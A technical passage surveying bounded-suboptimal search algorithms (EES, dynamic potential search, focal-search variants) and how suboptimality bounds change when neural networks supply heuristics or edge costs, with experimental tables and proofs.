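Thayer and Ruml tested EES on six kinds of problem, including the travelling salesman problem, pathfinding on grids and planning for a robot that vacuums a floor. The table shows how much processor time other algorithms used relative to EES, averaged over the six. Optimistic search runs weighted A\* with a weight larger than w, then expands states with the smallest f until it can prove that the plan is within a factor of w of optimal.

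| Algorithm | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Weighted A\* | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| A\*ε, ordered by d | 50.4 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The last row shows the stall clearly. At a factor of 1.5, A\*ε took 50 times as long as EES, but at a factor of 5, where the limit hardly matters, A\*ε was faster. The averages make EES look a little better than it was, since it was not the fastest algorithm on any of the six problems. It came second or third on all of them, while each of its rivals did very badly on at least one.

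EES also has to maintain three sorted lists, and this overhead matters most when expansions are fast, as on grids. *Simpler Bounded Suboptimal Search* (Hatem and Ruml, 2014) reduces it with simplified versions of EES and A\*ε that expand about as many states as the originals but finish significantly faster.

### Dynamic potential search

Dynamic potential search (DPS) needs neither learned estimates nor a count of steps. Gilon and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm for fixed budgets. It expands the state with the largest potential,

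u(n) = (w · f_min − g(n)) / h(n).

The numerator is the part of the current cost limit left after the path to n. Dividing it by h(n) gives the largest factor by which h can underestimate the remaining cost without a plan through n exceeding the limit. Suppose the limit is 120. A state with g = 60 and h = 50 has a potential of 60 / 50 = 1.2, and a state with g = 90 and h = 20 has a potential of 30 / 20 = 1.5. Both have f = 110, but DPS expands the second first because its h can be too low by a larger factor.

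The state with the largest potential always belongs to FOCAL, so DPS can leave out the separate list. For the state m with the smallest f, the potential works out as w + (w − 1) · g(m) / h(m), which is at least 1. The largest potential in OPEN is therefore at least 1 as well, and u(n) ≥ 1 is just another way of writing f(n) ≤ w · f_min. (Where h is zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the planner checks directly that g is within the limit.)

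Every potential changes when f_min changes, so the planner has to sort OPEN again. Gilon and colleagues reduce this work by grouping states with the same g and h, since these always have the same potential. In one set of 15-puzzle runs, OPEN grew to about 1.87 million states, but these formed only 47 groups, and f_min rose on ten occasions.

Neither DPS nor EES is better everywhere. The table gives the average number of expansions on problems from Gilon and colleagues' experiments.

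| Problem | w | Weighted A\* | EES | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 101 pancakes | 1.11 | 27,612 | 26,688 | 912 |
| Dock robot moving containers | 1.5 | 47,460 | 52,805 | 23,189 |
| Vacuum robot, equal costs | 3 | 21,000 | 8,137 | 18,714 |
| Vacuum robot, dirt adds weight | 3 | 148,189 | 18,933 | 144,171 |

The pancake figures cover only the 68 instances that all three algorithms solved within a limit of five million generated states. DPS solved all 100, and EES solved 75.

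Part of the explanation is d, the estimated number of remaining steps. When every action costs the same, remaining cost and remaining steps are the same quantity, so EES gains nothing from estimating both. This is true of both the pancake problem and the first vacuum problem, but plans in the vacuum problem run to more than 800 steps, against about 50 in the 15-puzzle, which gives EES far more data for learning ĥ. When Gilon and colleagues reduced the amount of dirt, which shortened the plans, EES performed worse relative to the other algorithms.

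DPS works best when the error of h grows in proportion to h. Under that assumption, the state with the largest potential is the most likely to lead to a plan within the limit. The assumption roughly holds for the pancakes and the dock robot. It fails in a version of the 15-puzzle where moving tile n costs 1/n, and DPS solved far fewer instances of that version than EES did. In *Dynamic Potential Search on Weighted Graphs*, Gilon, Felner and Stern later proposed a variant that counts edges instead of adding up their costs.

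DPS also works better than EES with a weak heuristic. The usual heuristic for the pancake puzzle counts pairs of adjacent pancakes whose sizes are not consecutive. With 40 pancakes and w = 1.2, EES solved every instance and expanded about three times as many states as DPS. When Gilon and colleagues made the heuristic ignore the two smallest pancakes, DPS still solved every instance, but EES solved only 17% of them and expanded 180 times as many states as DPS on those it solved.

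### Taking turns

EES's rule for when to raise f_min depends on estimates that may be poor. In *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*, Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022) replaced it with a simple rotation between three queues. The first contains the states in FOCAL in some chosen order, the second contains the same states ordered by f̂, and the third contains all of OPEN ordered by f. The planner expands the front state of each queue in turn, so about a third of its expansions go directly towards raising f_min.

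The experiment compared three orders for the first queue: the number of remaining steps d, the potential from DPS, and expected effort. Expected effort is the estimated number of steps divided by the estimated probability that the resulting plan will be within the limit. The experiment used 1,652 problems from 48 planning domains, with 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The table shows the results for w = 1.5. Expansions and times are geometric means over the problems that every method solved.

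| Method | Problems solved | Expansions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effort alone | 894 | 734 | 1.09 |
| EES | 967 | 558 | 0.91 |
| Rotation with potential | 982 | 665 | 1.05 |
| Weighted A\* | 995 | 569 | 0.65 |
| DPS | 1,012 | 472 | 0.55 |
| Rotation with d | 1,025 | 383 | 0.65 |
| Rotation with expected effort | 1,052 | 371 | 0.65 |

The benefit of the rotation is clearest with expected effort. Without the rotation, that planner solved fewer problems than weighted A\*, because f_min rose much too slowly. Adding it increased the number of problems solved in 38 domains and reduced it in none. But the rotation made DPS worse, and Fickert and colleagues could not establish why. They also found that leaving out either the queue ordered by f or the one ordered by f̂ hurt performance.

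On puzzles and driving problems, the rotation with d was the fastest method overall. In planning, the best rotation led but solved only 57 more problems than weighted A\*, about 3% of the set. When w is very large, the rotation still uses expansions on a bound that hardly matters, while EES becomes a pure search for the nearest goal.

### Probabilistic focal search

Vu Duc and colleagues take an even simpler approach to the same problem in a September 2026 preprint. At each step, their planner follows the usual rule for FOCAL with probability p and otherwise expands the state with the smallest f. Setting p to 1 gives ordinary focal search, and setting it to 0 gives the order of A\*. The original proof covers every value of p because the state with the smallest f is always in FOCAL.

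They compared this with ordinary focal search at seven factors from 1.05 to 2, using p = 0.7. The 15-puzzle runs covered three ways of assigning costs to moves.

| Problem | Solved, ordinary | Solved, probabilistic | Mean expansions, ordinary | Mean expansions, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 44.3% | 83.6% | 1,902,000 | 748,000 |
| Travelling salesman, 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% | 446,200 | 25,800 |
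| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% | 526,800 | 67,200 |
| Pancakes | 70.2% | 72.0% | 24,500 | 21,400 |

In the means, each failed run counts as the largest number of expansions that either method needed in that setting. This hides the probabilistic version's worse performance on the pancake puzzle, where it expanded about 35% more states on instances that both methods solved.

Single runs on two problems at w = 1.25 show how the methods differ. In a 15-puzzle where heavier tiles cost more to move, ordinary focal search stayed at the same f_min for long stretches and needed 444,774 expansions. The probabilistic version raised f_min sooner, which let useful states into FOCAL, and finished after 43,972. In a problem with 101 pancakes, f_min was 98 throughout, so the limit was always 122.5. The plan both methods found cost 117, which was within that limit. Ordinary focal search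 found it in 147 expansions, and the probabilistic version made the same 147 plus 30 that didn't help.

A loose factor has the same effect. On the 50-city problems with w = 1.05, the probabilistic version solved 77 of 100 instances and ordinary focal search solved 25. At w = 2, both solved all 100, but the probabilistic version took nearly twice as long. No single value of p (0.6, 0.7 or 0.8) was best for every problem.

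Ordinary focal search is a weak baseline for probabilistic focal search. Its tendency to stall has been known for years, and the rotation of Fickert and colleagues already gives about the same share of expansions to the state with the smallest f as probabilistic focal search does. DPS is a stronger baseline. In the same experiments, DPS with no random choices solved 94.0% of the pancake runs, compared with 72.0% for probabilistic focal search, although it solved fewer of the other problems. The random choice did help in an anytime search on a harder routing problem, in which a tour has to serve a required number of customers. The search found at least one plan for 189 of 234 medium-sized instances with the random choice and for 82 without it.

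### A learned policy as the guide

A planner can expand the states in FOCAL in any order, so it can use a trained model to choose the order. Araneda, Greco and Baier (2021) did this in *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* with a policy, a neural network that takes a state and assigns a probability to each action. They define its accuracy as the share of states in which its top choice begins an optimal plan. Even a highly accurate policy can be unreliable when followed without search. If a 15-puzzle policy is right 95% of the time, its chance of getting 50 moves in a row right is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%.

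The rules tested fall into two families. The first scores a state by the probability that the policy assigns to the whole path to it, or to only the last action. The second counts discrepancies, which are steps where the path departs from the policy's top choice, and expands the state with the fewest.

Counting discrepancies has a justification in probability. Suppose that each state has exactly one optimal action, that the policy has accuracy a, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the other actions. If there are b actions to choose from, a path with k steps that follow the policy and m that depart from it is the beginning of an optimal plan with probability

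a^k · ((1 − a) / (b − 1))^m.

If the policy is 90% accurate and there are four actions, each step that follows the policy multiplies this probability by 0.9, and each departure multiplies it by 0.033. One departure lowers the probability as much as about 32 steps of agreement, so a planner loses little by counting only the departures.

To control the accuracy exactly, Araneda and colleagues first used artificial policies, which they made by solving small problems completely and then inserting errors. They set the accuracy at levels from 70% to 100% and ran focal search on the 8-puzzle, a nine-pancake problem and an eight-block stacking problem. Once the accuracy reached about 80%, focal search with the discrepancy rules generally expanded fewer states than weighted A\* and returned lower-cost plans. For the blocks, where the admissible heuristic was weak, 70% was enough. On the pancakes,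 where it was strong, weighted A\* took less time despite expanding more states, because it maintains only one list.

They then trained a network for the 15-puzzle on about 1.5 million examples from optimal solutions, and it reached 87.5% accuracy. On the 100 standard instances with w = 2, counting discrepancies needed about a tenth as many expansions as weighted A\*. It was only roughly three times faster, because running the network made each expansion about ten times slower. At w = 1.5, several of the rules still needed fewer expansions than weighted A\*, but only the plain count of discrepancies was faster. When w is very close to 1, most of the search effort goes into raising f_min, and a policy can do little to speed that up.

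For comparison, the study tested a search that had no cost bound and nearly always followed the policy's top choice. It was usually the fastest method on the small problems, but on the 15-puzzle very few of its plans were within 1.5 times the optimum. Focal search used the same network and kept every plan within the bound.

The 80% threshold comes from small problems and artificial policies whose errors are equally likely everywhere. The trained network, however, solved the first ten of the standard instances optimally by itself but did poorly on harder ones, so a single accuracy figure may not predict how well a policy will guide a search. The study measured its gains against weighted A\* and did not test EES or DPS. Without a trained model, DPS had already beaten weighted A\* by a factor of 30 on the 101-pancake problem.

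## Learned heuristics that can overestimate

If a model only chooses which state in FOCAL to expand next, the suboptimality guarantee still holds, because f_min comes from an admissible heuristic. But many problems have no known good admissible heuristic, so researchers train a neural network to estimate the remaining cost and use its output as h. Every edge cost in this section is exact, so the network's estimate is the only source of error. The proofs so far require that h never exceed h\*, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. We can repair the proofs if we know how far h can exceed h\*.

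### From heuristic error to plan cost

Suppose that h(n) is at most (1 + α) · h\*(n) at every state, for some α of at least 0. Weighted A\* selects a goal that it reached at cost C. As before, OPEN contains a state n on a cheapest plan with g(n) already exact, so

C ≤ g(n) + w · h(n) ≤ g(n) + w(1 + α) · h\*(n) ≤ w(1 + α) · C\*.

Only the middle step differs from the original proof. The result also follows without algebra, because h / (1 + α) is admissible and weighting it by w(1 + α) gives the same priorities as weighting h by w. With w = 1.5 and α = 0.2, the solution is guaranteed to cost at most 1.8 times the optimum.

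The error may instead have a fixed limit, so that h(n) is at most h\*(n) + ε. (Here ε is an amount of cost. It is unrelated to the ε that some papers use for w − 1.) The same steps give

C ≤ g(n) + w · (h\*(n) + ε) ≤ w · C\* + w · ε.

A fixed error matters less when the optimal cost is high. With w = 1.5 and ε = 2, a problem with an optimal cost of 50 has a limit of 78, or 1.56 times the optimum. If the optimal cost is 5, the limit is 10.5, or 2.1 times the optimum.

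The two limits can differ widely for the same heuristic. In the five-town example, the learned h was 10 for town B, where the correct value is 2, and A\* returned a plan that cost 11 when the optimum was 8. The overestimate is 8 in absolute terms and a factor of 5 in relative terms, so the fixed-error formula limits the plan's cost to 8 + 8 = 16, while the relative formula limits it only to 5 × 8 = 40. Near the goal h\* is small, so a modest error there makes α large.

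Both limits require re-expansions, because weighted A\* can safely skip them only with a consistent heuristic, which a neural network rarely provides.

Overestimation also makes the certificate C / f_min unreliable. In the same example, after A\* expands town C, the smallest f in OPEN is 11. The certificate gives a ratio of 11 / 11 = 1, but the true ratio is 1.375. If α is known, the planner can use f_min / (1 + α) as its lower bound on C\*. If ε is known, it can use f_min − ε. Focal search with a learned h then has the same two limits as weighted A\*.

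Only errors on an optimal plan can raise the cost of the returned plan. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that for A\* with re-expansions, the excess cost C − C\* is at most the largest value of h − h\* among the states on an optimal plan. If the model in the five-town example had overestimated by 8 at town C instead of B, A\* would have returned the optimal plan and expanded one fewer state.

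Without re-expansions, the known limit on excess cost is looser. It is the sum of the inconsistencies of all edges on the optimal plan after the first. An edge's inconsistency is how much more h falls along it than the edge costs. For example, if an optimal plan has ten steps of unit cost, and h is 1 too high at every second state, starting with the one after the start, and exact at the others, then five edges have an inconsistency of 1 and the limit is 5. With re-expansions, the limit is 1, the largest single error.

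### Why test error does not supply α or ε

Developers normally report a network's average error over a set of test states. The limits above depend on the largest overestimate, which can be very large even when the average error is low. A network that is exact on 9,999 states and 40 too high on the 10,000th has a mean error of 0.004 but an ε of 40.

Testing can't rule out overestimates when there are too many states to test them all. If we test 10,000 randomly drawn states and find no overestimates, we can be 95% confident that the rate of overestimation is below about 0.03%. In the 15-puzzle, which has ten trillion states, that still allows up to about three billion overestimates of unknown size. The theorem only requires that the heuristic not overestimate at the states on one optimal plan, but we can't identify those states before solving the problem.

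Overestimates also tend to go unnoticed during a search. When h is too low, the planner expands the state and soon finds that the goal is further away than estimated. When h is too high, the state moves to the back of the queue, and the planner may return a plan without ever expanding it, as happened with town B.

### DeepCubeA and batch weighted A*

The best-known planner of this kind is DeepCubeA, which Forest Agostinelli, Stephen McAleer, Alexander Shmakov and Pierre Baldi published in 2019. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) calls it the first machine-learning method to reliably solve puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube, the 35-puzzle and Lights Out without human guidance.

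DeepCubeA learns without examples of solved problems. It generates training states, for instance by making random moves backwards from the goal, and computes a target for each. The target is zero at the goal. Elsewhere, it is the minimum, over all successors, of the edge cost plus the successor's estimate from an older copy of the network. Only the edge cost in this sum is exact. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the target. A small training error therefore shows that the estimates at neighbouring states agree with each other, which is weaker than agreement with h\*.

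To solve a problem, DeepCubeA uses batch weighted A\*. Running a network on one state at a time wastes most of a graphics processor's capacity, so the planner expands the B states with the lowest priorities together and evaluates all their successors at once. The priority is

f(n) = λ · g(n) + h(n),

with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by λ gives g(n) + h(n) / λ and leaves the order unchanged, so this is weighted A\* with w = 1/λ. Hadar and colleagues use λ = 0.6 in their own runs with trained networks, which gives a nominal factor of 1.67. (A batch can contain a goal that isn't at the front of the queue, so to keep the factor the planner must check that no unexpanded state has a lower priority before it returns a plan.) The factor holds if h is admissible. For DeepCubeA's network, nobody has shown this, and nobody knows an α or ε that would replace it.

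The plans were nevertheless good. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) compared several methods on the 1,000 scrambled cubes from DeepCubeA's test set, counting each quarter turn of a face as one move.

| Method | Average moves | Optimal plans | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal solver | 20.64 | 100% | 2.05 million |
| DeepCubeA, 2019 results | 21.50 | 60.3% | 6.62 million |
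| DeepCubeA, later code release | 21.35 | 65.0% | 8.19 million |
| Takano's method | 21.26 | 69.6% | 4.18 million |

DeepCubeA's original plans were about 4% longer than optimal on average. Each quarter turn changes the parity of the corner arrangement, so the solutions of a given cube are either all even or all odd in length, and a suboptimal plan is too long by an even number of moves. The average excess was 0.86 moves across all plans, or about 2.2 moves across the 39.7% that were suboptimal, so most of those must have been exactly two moves too long. The optimal solver needed 182 gigabytes of memory for tables built with expert knowledge of the cube, and DeepCubeA doesn't use such tables. Takano's method has no cost guarantee either. It trains a network to predict the last move of a random scramble and then undoes the predicted moves, keeping only the most probable partial solutions at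 each depth.

These results are strong evidence about cubes scrambled in the same way, but they can't rule out a bad plan for some other cube, since the test covered only 1,000 of about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements. Even if all 1,000 plans were within the nominal factor, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that plans for fewer than 0.3% of similarly scrambled cubes exceed that factor. The user can't tell whether the plan for a new cube is one of these exceptions without some other lower bound on the cube's optimal solution length.

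Capping the network's output would give a proven ε for the cube. No cube needs more than 26 quarter turns, so if the planner replaces any larger estimate with 26, h exceeds h\* by at most 25 at any unsolved state. A\* would then return a plan at most 25 moves longer than the best. This guarantee is valid but allows plans more than twice the average optimal length, so it adds almost nothing to the measured results.

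Underestimates don't break the bound, but they can make the search very slow. When Hadar and colleagues retrained networks by DeepCubeA's method, they found regions of the state space where the network badly underestimated the remaining cost. In one state of the 35-puzzle, most tiles were in place and the rest were close, but solving the puzzle would still take many moves. The network estimated the remaining cost at 3.1, while networks trained by the paper's new methods estimated it at between 14.6 and 16.3.

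These methods start a short search of 10, 50 or 100 expansions from each sampled state and train on the states it reaches. In the full version, the target for a state is the lowest total of the path cost to the edge of that search and the network's estimate there, so more of each target is exact path cost. In one small example in the paper, a state is three steps from the goal, but its single-step target is 6 because the estimates at its neighbours are too high. The short search reaches the goal and sets the target to 3. On the Rubik's Cube, with one expansion at a time and ten minutes per problem, the networks trained with single-step targets solved only 68.8% of the test problems, fewer than any of the other networks. The new training reduces both overestimates and underestimates, but it doesn't make h admissible.

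### Training a network to stay below the true cost

Futuhi and Sturtevant try to restore admissibility by changing what the network learns and how training penalises its mistakes. Their network learns the contents of a pattern database, a table of exact distances in a simplified version of the problem. For the Rubik's Cube, the simplified version can include only the eight corner pieces, which have 88,179,840 arrangements. Solving the corners alone never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so the distance in the table is an admissible heuristic. The full corner table is 44 megabytes, and they aim to compress it into a much smaller network.

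Distances in the table are whole numbers, so the network treats each distance as a class and assigns it a probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy admissibility loss also distinguishes between wrong answers that are too high and wrong answers that are too low. If v is the correct value and p_k is the probability that the network gives to k, the loss for one example is

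−log [ Σ (k/v)^β · p_k ] − η · log p_v,

where the sum runs over values of k from 1 to v. The first part counts probability on any value that doesn't overestimate, with less credit for values far below v. A small β favours admissibility, and a large β favours higher estimates. The second part is ordinary cross-entropy with a small weight η, which draws the network towards the exact value.

Suppose the correct value is 8 and β = 1. One network assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the values 7, 8 and 9, and another assigns 0.5 each to 7 and 8. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same for both. In the new loss, the sum is 0.76 for the first network and 0.94 for the second, so training moves misplaced probability from 9 to 7.

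The table compares networks trained with each loss. It also includes a conventional compressed table, about the same size as the network, that groups entries and stores the lowest value in each group. A higher average value means stronger guidance, provided the values don't overestimate.

| Pieces in the database | Average value, full table | Average, compressed table | Average, network with new loss | Overestimated entries, new loss | Overestimated entries, ordinary loss |
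|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 6.84 | 8.76 | 0.00003% | 0.2% |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 6.83 | 7.45 | 0.002% | 1.4% |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.68 | 6.92 | 0.009% | 9% |

The new loss reduced overestimation by a factor of at least 700, though on the edge databases it also lowered the average estimate. With seven edges, ordinary training produced an average estimate of 8.44, very close to the full table's average, but it overestimated 1.4% of the entries. The average is therefore a poor guide to admissibility.

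On the corners, the network took up 1.9 megabytes, and a search using it generated fewer than half as many nodes as one using the compressed table. That comparison doesn't include the time needed to run the network.

Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner heuristic as fully admissible, but the overestimation rate they report corresponds to about 26 entries out of 88 million. Each entry covers roughly 500 billion arrangements of the full cube. An overestimated entry isn't too high for all of them, because the full cube often needs more moves than its corners alone, so a slightly inflated estimate may still not exceed the true cost. But A\*'s optimality guarantee requires a heuristic that never overestimates, so a rate close to zero isn't enough.

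Here a computer can easily close the gap by checking all 88 million entries. The largest overestimate found this way is a proven ε for the whole cube, because no arrangement has a true cost below its table entry. A planner could also store the correct values for the few overestimated entries in a small list and regain full admissibility. Neither remedy works for a network like DeepCubeA's, which takes the complete cube as its input.

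### Admissible on the tested states

Without a table that one can check completely, the usual alternative is to test a sample and correct the network by what the test finds. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, proposes such a method in a June 2026 preprint, with three safeguards against overestimation:

1. The training targets are like DeepCubeA's, but 0.1 lower, and they never fall below a simple admissible heuristic.
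2. The loss multiplies the squared error by 100 whenever the network's output is above its target.
3. After training, the method runs the network on 10,000 scrambled puzzles, finds the largest overestimate, and subtracts that amount from every later estimate.

If training starts from an admissible heuristic and reproduces each target exactly, the estimates never rise above h\*. A real network starts from random weights and reproduces its targets only approximately, so the method needs the third safeguard to catch the remaining errors. Subtracting a constant is enough if the constant is at least as large as the worst overestimate over all states, which can be larger than the worst overestimate in a sample.

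The method can also understate the network's overestimates, because it compares the network's output with the number of scrambling moves instead of h\*. Computing h\* for each scrambled puzzle would take a lot of computation. The number of scrambling moves is at least h\*, since undoing the scramble solves the puzzle, but it can be much larger. Suppose ten random moves leave a puzzle only six moves from the goal and the network estimates eight. The true overestimate is 2, but the method compares 8 with 10 and records none. The comparison can therefore only make the resulting correction too small, although Sahay calls the correction conservative.

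The main results cover three small puzzles. For the 2×2 cube, each search could expand at most 1,000 nodes.

| Puzzle and heuristic | Tested states without overestimation | Average nodes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, Manhattan distance | 100% | 17.5 | 100% |
| 8-puzzle, ordinary network | 66% | 11.7 | 100% |
| 8-puzzle, calibrated network | 100% | 13.8 | 100% |
| 3×3 Lights Out, simple heuristic | 100% | 495.5 | 100% |
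| 3×3 Lights Out, ordinary network | 100% | 205.7 | 100% |
| 3×3 Lights Out, calibrated network | 100% | 329.3 | 100% |
| 2×2 cube, no heuristic | 100% | 735.0 | 2% |
| 2×2 cube, ordinary network | 76% | 141.7 | 74% |
| 2×2 cube, calibrated network | 100% | 212.3 | 58% |

On the 8-puzzle, the calibrated network expanded 21% fewer nodes than Manhattan distance but more than the ordinary network, because its estimates were lower. The ordinary network overestimated the cost for a third of the tested states, yet every plan it returned was optimal, another sign that plan quality in tests is weak evidence of admissibility.

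Lights Out shows that a test set can miss overestimates. The 3×3 version has only 512 states, so Sahay could compute h\* for all of them. The ordinary network had no overestimates on the test set but overestimated 13.48% of all states. The difference is surprising because 10,000 scrambles should have reached most of the 512 states, and the preprint doesn't explain it. The calibrated network overestimated none of the 512 states, so it is admissible on this puzzle.

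For the 2×2 cube, the 100% figure is much weaker evidence. The preprint uses either the length of the plan found with the calibrated heuristic or the number of scrambling moves as the true cost. The plan's length equals the true cost only if the heuristic was already admissible. The puzzle has only 3.7 million states, so a breadth-first search from the goal would have given every exact distance. The abstract also gives different reductions in search effort from the results section, such as 83.0% instead of 71.1% on the 2×2 cube. The method needs an independent test on a larger puzzle.

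### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

A sample may support a claim about how often a plan will stay within the factor, even if it can't prove admissibility. Marco Ernandes and Marco Gori took this view in 2004. If a heuristic overestimates each state with probability p, and an optimal plan has d steps, A\* returns an optimal plan with probability (1 − p)^d. With p = 1% and d = 50, that is about 61%. The formula treats errors at different states as independent, although a network's errors at neighbouring states are likely to be related. It also requires d, which the planner doesn't know before solving the problem.

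Stern, Felner and Holte (2011), in *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search*, turned the idea into a usable stopping rule. A PAC search takes a factor w and a failure probability δ. For a start state drawn at random from a given distribution, its plan must cost at most w · C\* with probability greater than 1 − δ. Later work also calls this probably bounded-suboptimal search.

Their anytime planner checks after each new plan whether to stop. Let U be the cost of the best plan so far. The simplest test uses the distribution of optimal costs. The developer solves a large sample of problems optimally in advance, and the planner stops if more than a fraction 1 − δ of them have an optimal cost of at least U / w. Apart from U, this test uses no information about the problem at hand. If an admissible heuristic gives 40 for the start state, the optimal cost can't be 35, but sampled problems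 with an optimal cost of 35 can still count against stopping.

A better test uses the ratio of optimal cost to heuristic value, h\*/h, at the start state. Suppose w = 1.1, δ = 0.1, h is 50 at the start, and the planner has found a plan that costs 60. The plan is within a factor of 1.1 of optimal if the optimal cost is at least 60 / 1.1 = 54.5, which is 1.09 times h. More than 90% of the sampled problems had a ratio of at least 1.09, so the planner can stop. If the plan had cost 70, the required ratio would have been 1.27. Most sampled problems had a lower ratio, so the planner would have had to keep searching.

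To see why the test works, suppose the ratio C\*/h(s) is at least r on more than a fraction 1 − δ of all problems, where s is the start state. The planner stops when U ≤ w · r · h(s). If the current problem's ratio is at least r, then r · h(s) ≤ C\*, so U ≤ w · C\* and the plan is within the factor w. The plan can exceed that factor only on problems whose ratio is below r, which make up less than a fraction δ of the total.

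The argument does not depend on h being admissible, so a developer could apply the same test to a learned heuristic that sometimes overestimates. Some of the sampled ratios would then be below 1. Only the estimate at the start state matters, so the test does not need an α or ε that holds at every state. The planner would still need some other way to finish when no plan passes the test.

Stern and colleagues estimated the distribution from 1,000 instances of the 15-puzzle and tested the method on the 100 standard instances, which were not in the sample. Their admissible heuristic added distances from two pattern databases. They found plans with an anytime version of weighted A\*. The table shows the average number of expansions for a required factor of 1.25 and, in brackets, the share of plans within that factor.

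| Required confidence | Search weight 1.5 | Search weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,043 (100%) | 1,637 (90%) |
| 80% | 1,257 (100%) | 2,566 (93%) |
| 90% | 1,496 (100%) | 5,046 (97%) |
| 95% | 1,786 (100%) | 5,961 (99%) |
| Certain | 7,079 (100%) | 17,715 (100%) |

Accepting a 5% risk reduced expansions by a factor of three to four, and the share of successful plans was always above the required level. But a user who needs a factor of 1.25 could set the search weight to 1.25, which guarantees that the first plan is within that factor. This took 1,865 expansions, so accepting the risk has almost no advantage. For a factor of 1.1, a search weight of 1.1 took 9,369 expansions, while the PAC search at 95% confidence took at least 20,619. The PAC search did better for a factor of 1.5, taking 603 expansions compared with 782 for the fastest method that guaranteed the factor with certainty.

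The stated probability also depends on new problems coming from the same distribution as the sample. This is easy to arrange for the 15-puzzle, because a program can shuffle the tiles at random and check whether the result is solvable. There is no similarly simple procedure for a warehouse or a road network, and Stern and colleagues acknowledge that representative sampling may be difficult in some domains. The developer must also solve every sampled problem optimally, which takes a lot of computation in the domains where people want a suboptimal planner. The developer does this only once for each domain and heuristic, so the effort may be worthwhile if the planner will solve many problems.

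Even with a perfect sample, the confidence applies to the collection of problems as a whole and may not apply to a particular problem. The permitted failures are concentrated among problems where h is already close to the optimal cost. With δ = 0.1, a user who mostly has such problems could see far more than 10% of plans exceed the factor.

### How many training problems are enough

PAC search takes a heuristic as given and samples problems to decide when to stop. Learning theory can also relate the number of problems used to train a heuristic to its average loss on new problems. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) studies a graph with n states, where the heuristic is a list of n numbers, one for each state. All problems share the same states and goal, but the start state and edge costs may vary. Each problem is drawn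 independently from one unknown distribution.

Suppose there are N training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those problems, the average excess cost on new problems satisfies

E[C − C\*] ≤ (average inconsistency in training) + O(H · √((n + log(1/δ)) / N)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term adds up the inconsistency along the cheapest plan of each training problem, as in the limit for A\* without re-expansions, and takes the average. The second term allows for the possibility that the heuristic fits the training problems better than new ones. H is the largest total inconsistency that can occur on any problem.

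The number n enters through the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a family of heuristics is. It is the size of the largest set of problems for which one can choose target values so that heuristics in the family can put the results above or below those targets in every possible combination. Measuring excess cost directly gives a term with n² in place of n. Sakaue and Oki obtain the smaller term by measuring inconsistency, which has a simpler mathematical form and is never less than the excess cost. The result covers every possible heuristic at once, so it applies regardless of the training method.

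Futuhi and Sturtevant tighten the first term for A\* with re-expansions by replacing the total inconsistency with the largest overestimate on the lowest-cost plan. They also show that the number of entries in a pattern database can largely replace n when the heuristic is based on that database. For a neural network, their bound depends mainly on the number of layers and weights, and it can cover problems with different goals. In an experiment with the corner database, the gap between training and new problems shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as the theory predicts.

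Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the second term to a tenth of H takes about 100n training problems. For a road map with 10,000 junctions, that is a million problems, each of which has to be solved optimally. For the 15-puzzle, it would be about 10^15 problems, a hundred times the number of states, so computing h\* for every state would take less work.

An average is also a poor guide to any one plan, although it limits how common bad plans can be. If the expected excess is at most 2, then at most one problem in ten can have an excess of 20 or more, because otherwise those problems alone would push the average above 2. This again assumes that new problems come from the training distribution. If a delivery company trained its heuristic on last year's trips to a single depot, the result no longer applies once the company serves a new part of the city.

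## How errors in learned edge costs change the bound

When a model supplies the edge costs, the planner's suboptimality guarantee, with factor w, holds only for the learned cost ĉ. To extend the guarantee to the true cost c, we need a limit on how far ĉ can be from c. Obtaining that limit is a separate problem, so the results below assume the limit is known.

### Errors proportional to the cost

Suppose that the learned cost of every edge lies between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times its true cost. With δ = 0.2, the model is never off by more than 20%. Let P be the plan that the planner returns and Q the plan that is cheapest under c. Since a path cost is a sum of edge costs, the same limits apply to whole plans, and

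(1 − δ) · c(P) ≤ ĉ(P) ≤ w · ĉ(Q) ≤ w(1 + δ) · c(Q) = w(1 + δ) · C\*.

The middle inequality is the planner's own guarantee. P is within a factor of w of the cheapest plan under ĉ, and Q can't cost less than that plan under ĉ. Dividing by 1 − δ gives

c(P) ≤ w · (1 + δ) / (1 − δ) · C\*.

With w = 1.5 and δ = 0.2, the factor is 1.5 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 2.25.

The two limits on ĉ apply to different plans. The model must not underestimate edge costs too much on the returned plan, because a plan with a high true cost could then appear to have a low one. It also must not overestimate them too much on the optimal plan, because the planner could then pass over that plan. Overestimates on the returned plan and underestimates on the optimal plan don't weaken the bound, and errors on edges outside both plans don't enter the calculation.

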